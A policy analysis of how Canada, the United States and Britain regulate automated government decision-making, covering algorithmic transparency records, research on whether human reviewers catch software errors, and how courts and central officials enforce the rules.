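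To prove that a record is missing, an outsider has to learn about the tool some other way, show that it is in scope and rule out an exemption. Critics of DWP's tool for detecting fraud in Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment, had information from other sources. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the tool correctly flagged claims leading to about 2,300 rejections a year, less than 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, questioned whether the tool is proportionate given such limited gains. In a fairness analysis published on GOV.UK, DWP defends the tool partly by citing the scale of fraud and the tool's effectiveness.

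Selman's objection concerns the tool's value and is not evidence of a missing record, but it does show what a useful record should contain. To judge whether the tool is worth using, a reader needs to know more than that it scores claims for fraud and that an officer reviews them. The record should also include how many claims the tool flags, how many of those are fraudulent and how long honest claimants wait while officers check.

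An independent body could test completeness fairly cheaply by searching three departments' software contracts and data protection assessments for tools that meet the scope test but have no record. If it found none in a sample of 50 tools, the government's claim would be much more believable. The government's spending controls should also help, because a team must commit to publishing a record before it gets money for a tool, but they will not uncover tools that departments already use.

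### Do the records increase public trust?

In its account of progress on digital government, the Government Digital Service reports that in March 2026 it evaluated how well the records increase public understanding of, and trust in, the government's use of algorithmic tools. It describes the method only as an analysis of published records and says the work provided insights for the future of public reporting, but it gives no sample, measure or result. This is not enough evidence to conclude that the records have increased trust.

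The method is also a poor fit for the question, because analysing records can show whether they are complete and easy to read, but measuring their effect on trust requires asking people. The government could take a sample of benefit claimants and show only a random half the record for a tool that affects them. It could then ask everyone in the sample how the tool works, who makes the decision and how to appeal, and also ask about trust.

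Helping readers understand a tool is a better goal for these records than increasing trust in it. If a record shows that officers spend thirty seconds on each case, readers should trust the tool less, and the record will have informed them properly. A department that wanted above all to increase trust would have a reason to leave that detail out.

Few people are likely to read the records. According to the Open Government Partnership, the government's early research found that members of the public liked the information to be available but might not look for it themselves, and wanted specialists to examine it for them. Gavin Freeguard of Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have a say over data, thinks civil society organisations can do this and pass on what they learn. He welcomes the standard but does not think it is enough to earn trust. He wants politicians to explain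 what they mean by AI and which problems it will solve, and to ask different communities what limits they would put on its use.

The government is also considering recommendations from a review of the standard with CEIMIA, a Canadian centre of expertise on AI. Publishing figures on overrides, review times and successful appeals would be a good first step, since the most likely readers are specialists, who could use them to judge whether the officers described in a record change any decisions.

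## Do human reviewers catch the errors of automated systems?

Human reviewers catch some errors, but they miss others and overturn some correct decisions. In a large European experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. Dutch police officers trusted automated advice more when it matched their own judgment. Reviewers probably do better when they have enough time, real authority and their own sources of information, but the Canadian, US and British rules guarantee very little of this.

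### Green's critique of human oversight policies

Ben Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments rely on human oversight without evidence that people can do it. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment when the system produces a particular result, such as a judge's decision whether to follow a risk score.

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, 8 were guidance, and 10 concerned risk assessment tools in US criminal justice and child welfare. He found that the documents took three approaches.

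| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by software | 20 | The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 | An agency can escape the restriction by adding a token human |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive, in its 2021 version | People tend to override systems in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | The ICO's 2020 guidance on auditing AI | No document sets a standard for "meaningful", and the usual suggestions rarely improve decisions |

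The ICO's 2026 draft guidance partly answers the last objection, because it lists what a reviewer must do for human involvement to count. But a reviewer could do everything on the list and still make worse decisions than the software.

The research Green cites shows that people sometimes trust automated systems too much and sometimes override them too readily. Police in London believed that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. US judges often departed from risk assessments, typically to detain people whom the tool had recommended for release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

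According to Green, judging a prediction is harder than making one. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. The argument is strong for predictions of the future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, because the judge has no answer to compare with the score. It is weaker for facts that an official can look up. An officer who could not match a million tax records by hand can still notice that a record belongs to a man in a different city.

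Green's other main claim is that oversight policies make flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and courts have no reason to use scores that may only confirm what judges would have decided anyway.

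Human oversight also shifts blame from the people who choose a system to the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor detective work, although he had said himself that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose such a system deserve more of the blame than the detective who used it.

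The US hiring guidance is a fairly direct example of what Green feared, because an official's independent review can exempt an agency from testing and monitoring the tool. But these examples do not prove that agencies would have rejected the tools without a promise of human oversight.

### Green's alternative and the replies

Green does not want to remove people and let the software decide alone. He proposes that an agency justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, since Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate they became. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

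- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.
- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should do most of the work, and too much human involvement could make the results worse.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and software to work together would have to show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first with laypeople, which is quick, and then with the officials who would use it. The agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the city council agrees.

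The tests are the best part of this proposal. Canada's impact assessment and peer review already resemble the written justification, but a Canadian department can complete both without checking whether its officers notice the system's mistakes. Requiring public approval for every system is harder to defend. It makes sense for a system that scores families for risk of child neglect, but an elected council would struggle to give serious attention to every tool that sorts applications.

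Other scholars have focused on how to make oversight work. The European Data Protection Supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The report also describes Laux's proposal to design institutions on the assumption that reviewers will sometimes be biased or careless. He would rotate reviewers, have several people share decisions, and test reviewers' performance and publish the results.

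These proposals are compatible with much of what Green says, and he accepts that better design could improve oversight. They differ from his position mainly on what an agency should do in the meantime. Green would presume that oversight does not work until the agency shows that it does, which seems right for decisions where someone could lose a home or a visa.

Another argument for human review does not depend on error rates. *Better Together*, an article about the EU's AI Act, links human oversight to preventing bias and to fairness, in the sense of accountability and empathy. A woman who loses her disability benefit may reasonably want a person to hear her case and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. But a government that requires review for this reason should not also count it as protection against error.

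### Experiments with officials and other professionals

The largest experiment with professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) tested whether people would resist a discriminatory system.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants for jobs and loans. The participants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

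In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers told those with AI which model they had, and warned the people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, probably because of participants' own preferences. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones.

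The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an earlier account of the same study, reports that participants largely ignored the AI's advice. They can still have been "just as likely" to follow one model as the other if they followed each fairly rarely. In that case, giving bad advice as much weight as good advice would be a bigger problem than obeying the software.

The payment scheme may also have affected the result. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose did well, and the generic models predicted performance better than the fair ones (about 92% accuracy against 85% in the banking task), so participants had a financial reason to accept the discrimination. This makes the experiment a weaker test of whether people can recognise bias, but a fairly realistic test of how they respond to it, since banks also reward staff for loans that customers repay. In follow-up interviews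 and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted better guidance on when to override the model.

In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen describe a 2021 study of 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read up to three short scenarios about a cash machine robbery, a burglary and a stabbing, and chose which of two places to go to as the suspects fled. A mock AI system recommended one of the places. The researchers knew from earlier interviews with officers which place most would pick. For instance, officers expect cash machine robbers to head for the motorway.

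Officers rated advice that matched this professional judgment as more trustworthy, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer would follow the advice by about 28%, although the plausible range is 1% to 62%. Selten and colleagues conclude that automation bias seems to be less of a problem in frontline work than confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. They see the same pattern in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), who found that decision-makers were more likely to trust recommendations that fitted existing stereotypes.

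This is some of the better evidence that officials do not simply obey software, but it cannot show how many errors officers would catch. The experiment measured their trust in advice they found plausible or surprising, not in advice known to be right or wrong. The officers also had little experience with such systems, and Selten and colleagues note that automation bias mainly occurs in fields where people have used highly reliable systems for a long time. An officer who has seen 500 good recommendations may check the next one less carefully than an officer seeing their first.

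If reviewers compare advice with their own expectations, they will tend to catch errors that look odd and miss errors that match their prejudices. They may also reject advice that is better than their own judgment. In *All Cops Are Bayesian*, González, De Martini and colleagues found this with police officers who overestimated crime in groups that were over-represented in the data. An algorithm that corrected for this over-representation did not improve predictions, because officers who had not allowed for it overrode the corrections.

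*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets did not seem any more willing than the public to follow correct advice. Military training may have made them more sceptical of incorrect advice, although cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

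The most encouraging result comes from child welfare staff at work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied them in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), and Green acknowledges that the staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The EDPS describes a less encouraging experiment from 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, however experienced they were.

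The difference may be because the child welfare staff could compare the score with what a caller had told them, while the radiologists and the AI were looking at the same image. Accountability might matter too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An agency therefore cannot assume that a figure from a study of radiologists or police officers applies to its own benefits staff.

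### Do explanations help reviewers?

In most of these studies, explanations of a system's reasons either made little difference or made people trust the system more, even though seeing the reasons should help reviewers spot bad ones.

Selten and colleagues gave some of the Dutch officers a one-sentence reason for the recommendation, such as that robbers often flee by motorway. Average trust in surprising advice was 4.98 with a reason and 4.73 without one, while trust in expected advice was almost the same, at 5.25 and 5.26. The effect of explanations was not statistically significant. A larger study might find a small effect, but officers' existing beliefs would probably still matter more.

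*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports a similar experiment on predictive policing with retired police officers and laypeople. Explanations that combined text and pictures increased the officers' trust in the system without improving their decisions. No type of explanation helped people to trust the system only as much as was warranted.

Explanations of a system's recommendations can make human review worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easily understood explanation. Green cites research in which people trusted an algorithm more because of explanations that had nothing to do with how it worked.

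However, the EDPS also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), whose study suggests that good explanations can reduce over-reliance. Explanations helped most when they were simple, the task was hard and people had something to gain from being right.

Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether it gives the reviewer something to check. Suppose that software flags a housing claim as possible fraud. If the explanation is that "account history" added 30 points to the score, the officer can only decide whether this sounds reasonable, and it usually will. If the explanation is that the claimant's bank account also appears on someone else's claim, the officer can open that claim and may find that the two people are married. A department that wants explanations to improve review should therefore prefer ones that cite facts and documents over ones that list how much each factor added to the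 score.

This evidence concerns officials, and it is not a reason to stop explaining decisions to the people they affect.

### How much can review reduce errors?

Reviewers who catch many errors may still barely improve the overall result, because they also overturn correct decisions. Suppose that software makes 10,000 decisions and 500 of them are wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of the wrong decisions (200) but also overturn 2% of the 9,500 right ones (190). The number of errors falls from 500 to 490, and the error rate from 5.0% to 4.9%. At five minutes per case, the review takes about 833 hours.

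The figures are invented, but they illustrate a general problem. Because most decisions are right, reviewers who overturn a small share of the right ones can add as many errors as they remove, even if they correct a much larger share of the wrong ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 decisions under different assumptions.

| Software's error rate | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Decisions changed | Final error rate |
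|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 390 | 4.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 295 | 4.0% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 590 | 2.9% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 290 | 5.9% |
| 2% | 40% | 2% | 276 | 3.2% |

The reviewers in the last row are the same as in the first row, but they add errors overall because the software is more accurate. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct and *f* the share of right decisions that they overturn. Review reduces errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*), or equivalently if *e* is greater than *f* / (*c* + *f*). With *c* at 40% and *f* at 2%, the threshold is about 4.8%, so these reviewers add errors overall when the software's error rate is below that.

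An agency that improves its software should check whether its review process still helps. It might send reviewers only the cases in which the software is least certain, since errors should be more common there. Or it might ask reviewers to find a specific mistake in the record before they overturn a decision.

But some errors are worse than others, so the total number is not always the right measure. If all 10,000 decisions were refusals of a benefit, the reviewers would have restored payments to 200 people who were entitled to them and given payments to 190 who were not. A government might well think this was worth 833 hours. If the decisions were approvals of medicines, the reviewers would have kept 200 unsafe drugs off the market and 190 good ones from patients. Agencies should measure wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately and decide how much each matters.

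### What override rates can and cannot show

Departments can easily count how often officials override a system, but the count does not show whether the officials were right. In the table, reviewers who change 295 decisions leave an error rate of 4.0%, while those who change 290 leave a rate of 5.9%. The 390 overrides in the first example could have left anywhere from 110 errors, if all were corrections, to 890, if all were mistakes.

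A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the system is usually right or that reviewers rarely check it. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases.

A high override rate is not a sign of careful review either, as the US judges show. Green criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing it. He argues that an agency should improve or stop using a tool that needs many overrides. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) similarly advises against putting systems into use if they often need human help to avoid harm. But it also offers override frequency as a possible performance indicator,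 which could be risky because, if managers set a target for overrides, officers can meet it by rejecting good advice.

Override rates are more useful for comparisons. If two officers are randomly assigned similar cases, and one overrides 1% of them and the other 12%, at least one of them is probably reviewing badly. If overrides fall by half when the caseload doubles, officers may be running out of time. Green suggests checking overrides for racial disparities, which could reveal that officials give some groups the benefit of the doubt more readily. Canada's proposed duty to record overrides would help with these comparisons.

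An agency can measure how many errors reviewers catch only if it knows the right answers to some of the cases. It can have a sample checked independently or plant test cases among the real ones.

### What makes review effective?

The EDPS checklist turns the lessons of the 2025 report into practical measures. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, so it does not bind the three governments, but it is far more specific about reviewers' working conditions than their rules.

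The EDPS suggests setting a maximum workload for reviewers on each shift and giving them no other tasks during review. It also recommends rest periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions. A maximum workload is more useful than a general instruction to take care, because an auditor can check it. The EDPS also says that internal targets in Robodebt put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy.

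**Authority.** Reviewers may be formally allowed to override a decision but unable to do so in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. The EDPS reports that advisers could change the result, but they had too many cases and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides. The checklist recommends writing the power to override into the job description. It also recommends letting reviewers halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a general fault. Without this second power, they could only correct a recurring mistake one case at a time.

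Reviewers need something other than the system's output to compare it with, such as the original application. Some research suggests that people make better use of an algorithm if they record their own view before seeing its advice. But an officer who decides every case first saves no time by using the software, so an agency could require this step only for the most serious decisions and a random sample of the others. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the European Data Protection Supervisor suggests that more than one person check the case independently. A second reviewer who cannot see what the first one decided is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

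Officers who never learn which of their decisions were wrong have little chance to improve. When a claimant wins an appeal, the officer who confirmed the refusal should be told, and should learn what both the officer and the software missed. Such cases are also useful for training, since research cited by the EDPS shows that experiencing system failures during training can reduce automation bias. But Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the system.

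The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends inserting test cases into the work of people who review automated decisions, provided that the tests do not harm anyone or make the reviewers' work worse. Airport security uses similar tests. Security staff rarely see a real weapon, so their attention can easily drift. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into their X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows them whether they found or missed each one.

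A benefits office could test its officers by planting 100 faulty refusals over several months. If officers caught 40, they would probably be catching between 30% and 50% of real errors, as long as the planted errors resembled the real ones. The office would also need to include correct refusals, to see how often officers overturn them. It should tell officers that tests take place, but not when, and use the first results to fix the process rather than to punish people. Officers who expect punishment for missing a planted error may start overturning correct decisions to be safe.

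Experiments support two of these measures: asking reviewers for their own view before they see the system's output, and training them with examples of the system's errors. The case for limiting reviewers' workloads and letting them halt a system rests more on common sense and on examples of what went wrong without these measures.

The table shows how far each government's rules require the five conditions. The Canadian column uses the 2023 text, which the June 2025 amendments may have added to.

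| Condition | Canada's directive | US memorandum M-25-21 | UK's ATRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum time or workload limit | Not specified | Not required |
| Authority | An official makes the final decision at Levels III and IV | Human intervention must be "suitable" for the use | Not required, but the record must describe any review |
| Independent information | No duty to open the file before agreeing | Not specified | Not required |
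| Feedback to reviewers | Departments monitor results but need not tell reviewers how they did | Agencies monitor the system and train its operators, but need not tell them how they did | Not required |
| Seeded test cases | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Of the five, Canada and the United States clearly address only authority, and each US agency decides for itself what is suitable. In Britain, the ICO's draft guidance would add authority and independent information, but only where an organisation relies on human involvement to show that a decision is not solely automated.

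Test cases with planted errors would be the most valuable addition to any of these rules, because departments could use them to check whether the other conditions were working. For example, a department could test whether officers given ten minutes per case caught more planted errors than officers given five, and whether any improvement was worth the extra staff time.

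## Who can make an agency comply?

Central officials in all three countries can pressure a department that ignores the rules, but there is little evidence that they have used their strongest powers. People affected by a decision can also ask a court to review it. Those who have won relied on statutes, constitutional rights or the general duty to give adequate reasons, not on the rules about automation.

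### Sanctions and exceptions in Canada

The Financial Administration Act gives the Treasury Board the power to penalise breaches of the directive, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat refers departments to a separate compliance framework for the details. The board had disciplined nobody under the directive by about 2022, and the compliance evidence above includes no later case. This is not very surprising, because the board consists of ministers, who would have to penalise a cabinet colleague's department, probably over a missing assessment that few voters have heard of.

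It is easier to refuse permission than to punish someone afterwards. The board can refuse permission at Level IV, where a system cannot launch without its approval. But none of the ten systems whose levels are given above reached Level IV, so the board may rarely have had the chance to refuse.

The directive also requires departments that license proprietary software to keep the government's right to test it for an audit, investigation, enforcement action or court case, and to bring in outside reviewers. A vendor's trade secrets should therefore not stop an investigator or auditor from finding out why a system refused someone.

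A department that cannot comply may ask for an exception. Under the Government of Canada guide on scope, the team names the requirement it cannot meet and explains why. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the project and the department's chief information officer must approve the request, which then goes to the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board. The guide does not list grounds for granting an exception, require the result to be published or include examples of exceptions granted. US waiver rules are better in this respect because an agency must rely on one of two grounds and publish a summary.

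### OMB's reports and the duty to stop

The Office of Management and Budget can ask an agency at any time, including during periodic accountability reviews and through the yearly inventory, to prove that it applies the safeguards. It sets no penalty for failing to do so. The agency itself must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. The same agency therefore runs the tool, judges whether it complies and decides whether to switch it off.

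The Department of Labor said that it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements by the April 2026 deadline, and Veterans Affairs withdrew four uses. These are the clearest examples of any internal enforcement mechanism working. But accounts of the deadline describe only decisions by the agencies themselves and mention no orders from OMB, even though five departments had posted no update.

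OMB can put stronger pressure on agencies through their funding. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, explain that OMB has a budget side and a management side, which issues memoranda like these. (Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum while working at the White House.) OMB could ask about safeguards whenever an agency requests funds for a high-impact tool. The 2025 memorandum tells chief AI officers to help track spending on AI, but it does not make funding depend on the safeguards.

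### British spending controls

The British government has tied its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) to spending approval. In February 2025 it updated the commitments that departments must meet to get digital spending approved, according to PublicTechnology, a public-sector news site. Departments must now publish an ATRS record for any algorithmic tool "involved in decision making with public impact". A department that would ignore a reminder from a transparency team will probably listen to the officials who approve its spending.

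The funding condition has gaps, though. A team gets its money before the tool exists and publishes the record later, so somebody has to check after the launch that the record was published. A team that adapts software it already owns may not need approval at all. The government also offers "earned autonomy" to departments that assess their own projects rigorously, which presumably means fewer outside checks. PublicTechnology reports the new condition but does not mention any project that lost its funding for breaking it.

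### Can a court enforce an internal rule?

In judicial review, a court decides whether an official acted lawfully. It does not usually decide the claim itself, so a successful applicant normally gets a new decision from the same agency, which may refuse the claim again with better reasons.

Suppose Maria Silva loses a disability benefit after a department skips a safeguard its government requires. Whether she can rely on that breach depends on the country.

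Canadian courts can take a directive into account even though it is not law. In *Baker*, an immigration case from 1999, the Supreme Court treated the ministry's guidelines as a useful guide to how a reasonable official would use their power. Silva could therefore cite the missing safeguard as evidence that the decision was unreasonable. She would have a better chance if she also showed that the officer's reasons ignored her medical report.

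American courts can set aside an agency's action if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Under the Supreme Court's 1954 decision in *Accardi*, they also sometimes hold agencies to their own rules, though more readily to formal regulations than to internal guidance. Silva's argument is even harder to make because OMB states, in a footnote, that its memorandum creates no rights for the public. In the same footnote, OMB asks that the rest of the memorandum stay in force if a court blocks one part, so it evidently thought a lawsuit was possible.

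British courts give published policies more weight than Canadian or American courts do. In *Lumba*, a 2011 case about immigration detention, the Supreme Court held that a public body must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. Silva might use this principle against a department that never published an ATRS record. But the natural remedy would be to publish the record, because the standard does not require anyone to review her claim.

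### The Canadian cases on Chinook

The largest group of rulings comes from Canada's Federal Court and concerns Chinook, the spreadsheet-based tool that immigration officers use to process applications. One part displays an applicant's details in columns, and another offers ready-made reasons for refusal that the officer can adapt.

In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man refused a work permit argued that artificial intelligence had made the decision. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made it. In a passage quoted by the legal blog BC Injury Law, he accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, although the immigration department says its Chinook software uses no AI. In his view, the court had to decide whether the decision was reasonable and fair, whatever tools the officer had used.

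*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) traces how later judges applied this approach. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer overlook anything. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes consisted mostly of stock phrases that Chinook seemed to have generated. Justice Grammond said stock phrases were acceptable in principle but set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, he found that an officer had barely responded to a woman's account of her study plans. He did not blame Chinook for the error, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if the software gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

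*Mehrara* (2024) is the most informative of these cases because the applicants, an Iranian family, asked to see what Chinook had produced. The officer had doubted that one parent's proposed studies made sense for a self-employed workshop manager. Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not addressed the detailed evidence about that parent's career. But he did not require the government to produce the officer's working notes, the spreadsheet or the risk indicators that can appear in it. The officer testified that she did not know what the risk indicators were, and the file contained none. The judge warned, however, that systematically deleting material from Chinook might not be best practice.

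The court may since have become stricter with applicants. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests that *Pjetracaj* (2025) may be the first step toward a rule requiring "clear evidence" about the use of AI.

Broad challenges to automation have generally failed, while challenges to particular flaws in the reasoning have done better, according to Law360 Canada, a legal news service. Focusing on particular flaws makes sense when the mistake is visible in the reasons, but it works badly when an officer spends thirty seconds on a file and picks a ready-made paragraph that happens to fit. The applicant has to show how the software affected her case, but the best evidence may be in notes that the department has deleted or does not have to produce.

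As Karas and Asadi describe them, none of the five rulings depended on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive could still help future applicants indirectly. If departments had to tell refused clients how officers used a system's output, as the government proposed in 2024, applicants would start with some of the evidence that was missing from the Chinook cases.

Even a good case can take a long time. Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* (2026) reports that immigration cases at the Federal Court have more than quadrupled since 2020, and that some lawyers partly blame automated processing. A rise in applications or refusals could also explain the increase. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the legal blog *Administrative Law Matters*, argues that judicial review is a poor way to learn how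 governments use technology, and recommends access-to-information requests and new legislation instead.

### American suits over AI

No American suit appears to have directly tested OMB's statement that its memorandum gives the public no rights. The plaintiffs in the best-known cases have relied on other sources of law.

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, chose which grants to cancel. They used ChatGPT to help write justifications for cancelling grants because they related to diversity, and admitted that they had not examined the applications, according to CBS News.

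In May 2026, a federal judge ruled that the grant cancellations violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them (McMahon, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) reports that she also held that using AI "neither excuses presumptively unconstitutional conduct nor gives the Government carte blanche".

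Congress gave the power over these grants to the endowment's chair, who must normally hear from a council of 26 private citizens before deciding on an application. Outside experts and staff have usually assessed the application by then. Congress did not require the council's advice before every cancellation, but the power to decide is still the chair's. A statute of this kind protects human judgment better than a general call for oversight, because a court can check whether the official it names made the decision.

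Illinois and Chicago have sued over Mobile Fortify, the face-matching app that immigration agents use on the street. They argue that Congress allows agents to collect biometric data inside the country only after deportation proceedings have begun, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. They also allege that agents handcuffed Jesus Gutierrez, a US citizen who was not carrying identification, put him in an unmarked car and scanned his face before releasing him. If the court accepts their reading of the law, agents would have to stop many of these scans, however carefully they reviewed the matches.

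Other plaintiffs are still trying to learn what agencies do. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, has sued OMB and three other agencies for records on the use of AI to dismantle federal regulations. Such suits can produce evidence for a later challenge, but they do not change any decision by themselves.

### *Bridges* and other British remedies

The leading British case concerns the police, who are outside the mandatory part of the ATRS. South Wales Police used live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist, and scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, in Cardiff. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that this was unlawful for three reasons:

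- The police had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, which breached the right to privacy.
- Their data protection assessment was inadequate.
- They had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as the Equality Act required.

The police had pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court did not think this was enough to meet the equality duty, since people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The supplier's wish to keep its training data confidential did not excuse the police from investigating bias either. The equality duty also applies to government departments, so a department cannot assume that a human reviewer removes the need to test a system for bias.

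Police continued to use the technology after the ruling. The College of Policing issued national guidance in 2022, and in 2023 the National Physical Laboratory published tests of the software's accuracy by race and sex. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a specific legal framework for facial recognition. *Bridges* therefore led to better rules and better evidence, roughly as one should expect when a court objects to how the police used a system rather than to the system itself.

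A legal challenge can also make an agency change course before a court rules. In the same month as *Bridges*, the Home Office dropped a tool that sorted visa applications partly by nationality, after campaigners started a judicial review.

British claimants can also use data protection law. Shoosmiths expl
ains that a person can complain to the ICO about a breach and claim compensation for any damage, and that the ICO can fine the organisation. In 2022 the ICO fined a company that had profiled people using health data without their consent. A complaint is much cheaper than a court case, but the claimant still has to know that software was involved, and the ICO cannot order a department to award a benefit it has refused.

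### Should the duties be in a statute?

The fate of the American safeguards is part of the case for a statute. Friedler and Selbst were struck by how many survived the change of president in 2025, even though the memorandum shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700. They trace some of this continuity to Congress, which had written civil rights into the law, so the new administration could not drop the subject entirely. Notice and the opt-out, which OMB had added itself, disappeared. This suggests that putting something in a statute protects it, though it is only one example and the administration may have kept some safeguards because it found them useful.

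In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security adopted a directive that barred enforcement action based solely on a face match. The department has since rescinded it, according to EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a suit over the surveillance of protesters and legal observers. Agents therefore had a duty to look for other evidence only as long as the department chose to keep the directive.

A statute could also cover bodies that a directive does not reach, such as the Canada Revenue Agency, and give individuals a claim in court. Bellissimo Law Group (2026), a Canadian immigration law firm, calls for both legislated standards for decision-support systems and independent audits with public findings. The firm's clients would benefit, but the Chinook cases support its argument, since audits could uncover information that a single applicant cannot.

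In Britain, a bill introduced in the House of Lords would require public authorities to publish a risk assessment and a transparency record, keep automatic logs and make sure the final decision-maker can challenge a system's output. Shoosmiths report that the bill passed the Lords in February 2025 but had not started in the Commons by January 2026, and was unlikely to get further without government support.

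That delay is also an argument for directives. Canada's government changed its directive in 2023, and it might have waited years for Parliament to pass the same changes. Directives can also contain detail that no legislature would want to debate, such as the number of points for each answer in a questionnaire. Friedler and Selbst call the OMB memoranda "intermediate instruments" because they are specific enough for officials to follow but general enough to cover both software that detects invasive bullfrogs and a model that estimates veterans' risk of suicide. Somebody would have to write such instructions even if a statute existed.

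Governments can weaken a directive as quickly as they can improve it, and OMB weakened its rules in 2025. A law also needs less frequent updating if its terms are broad. Canada's definition of an automated decision system, for example, covers generative AI without mentioning it. But a statute doesn't guarantee strict rules. In 2025, Parliament relaxed the British limits on solely automated decisions.

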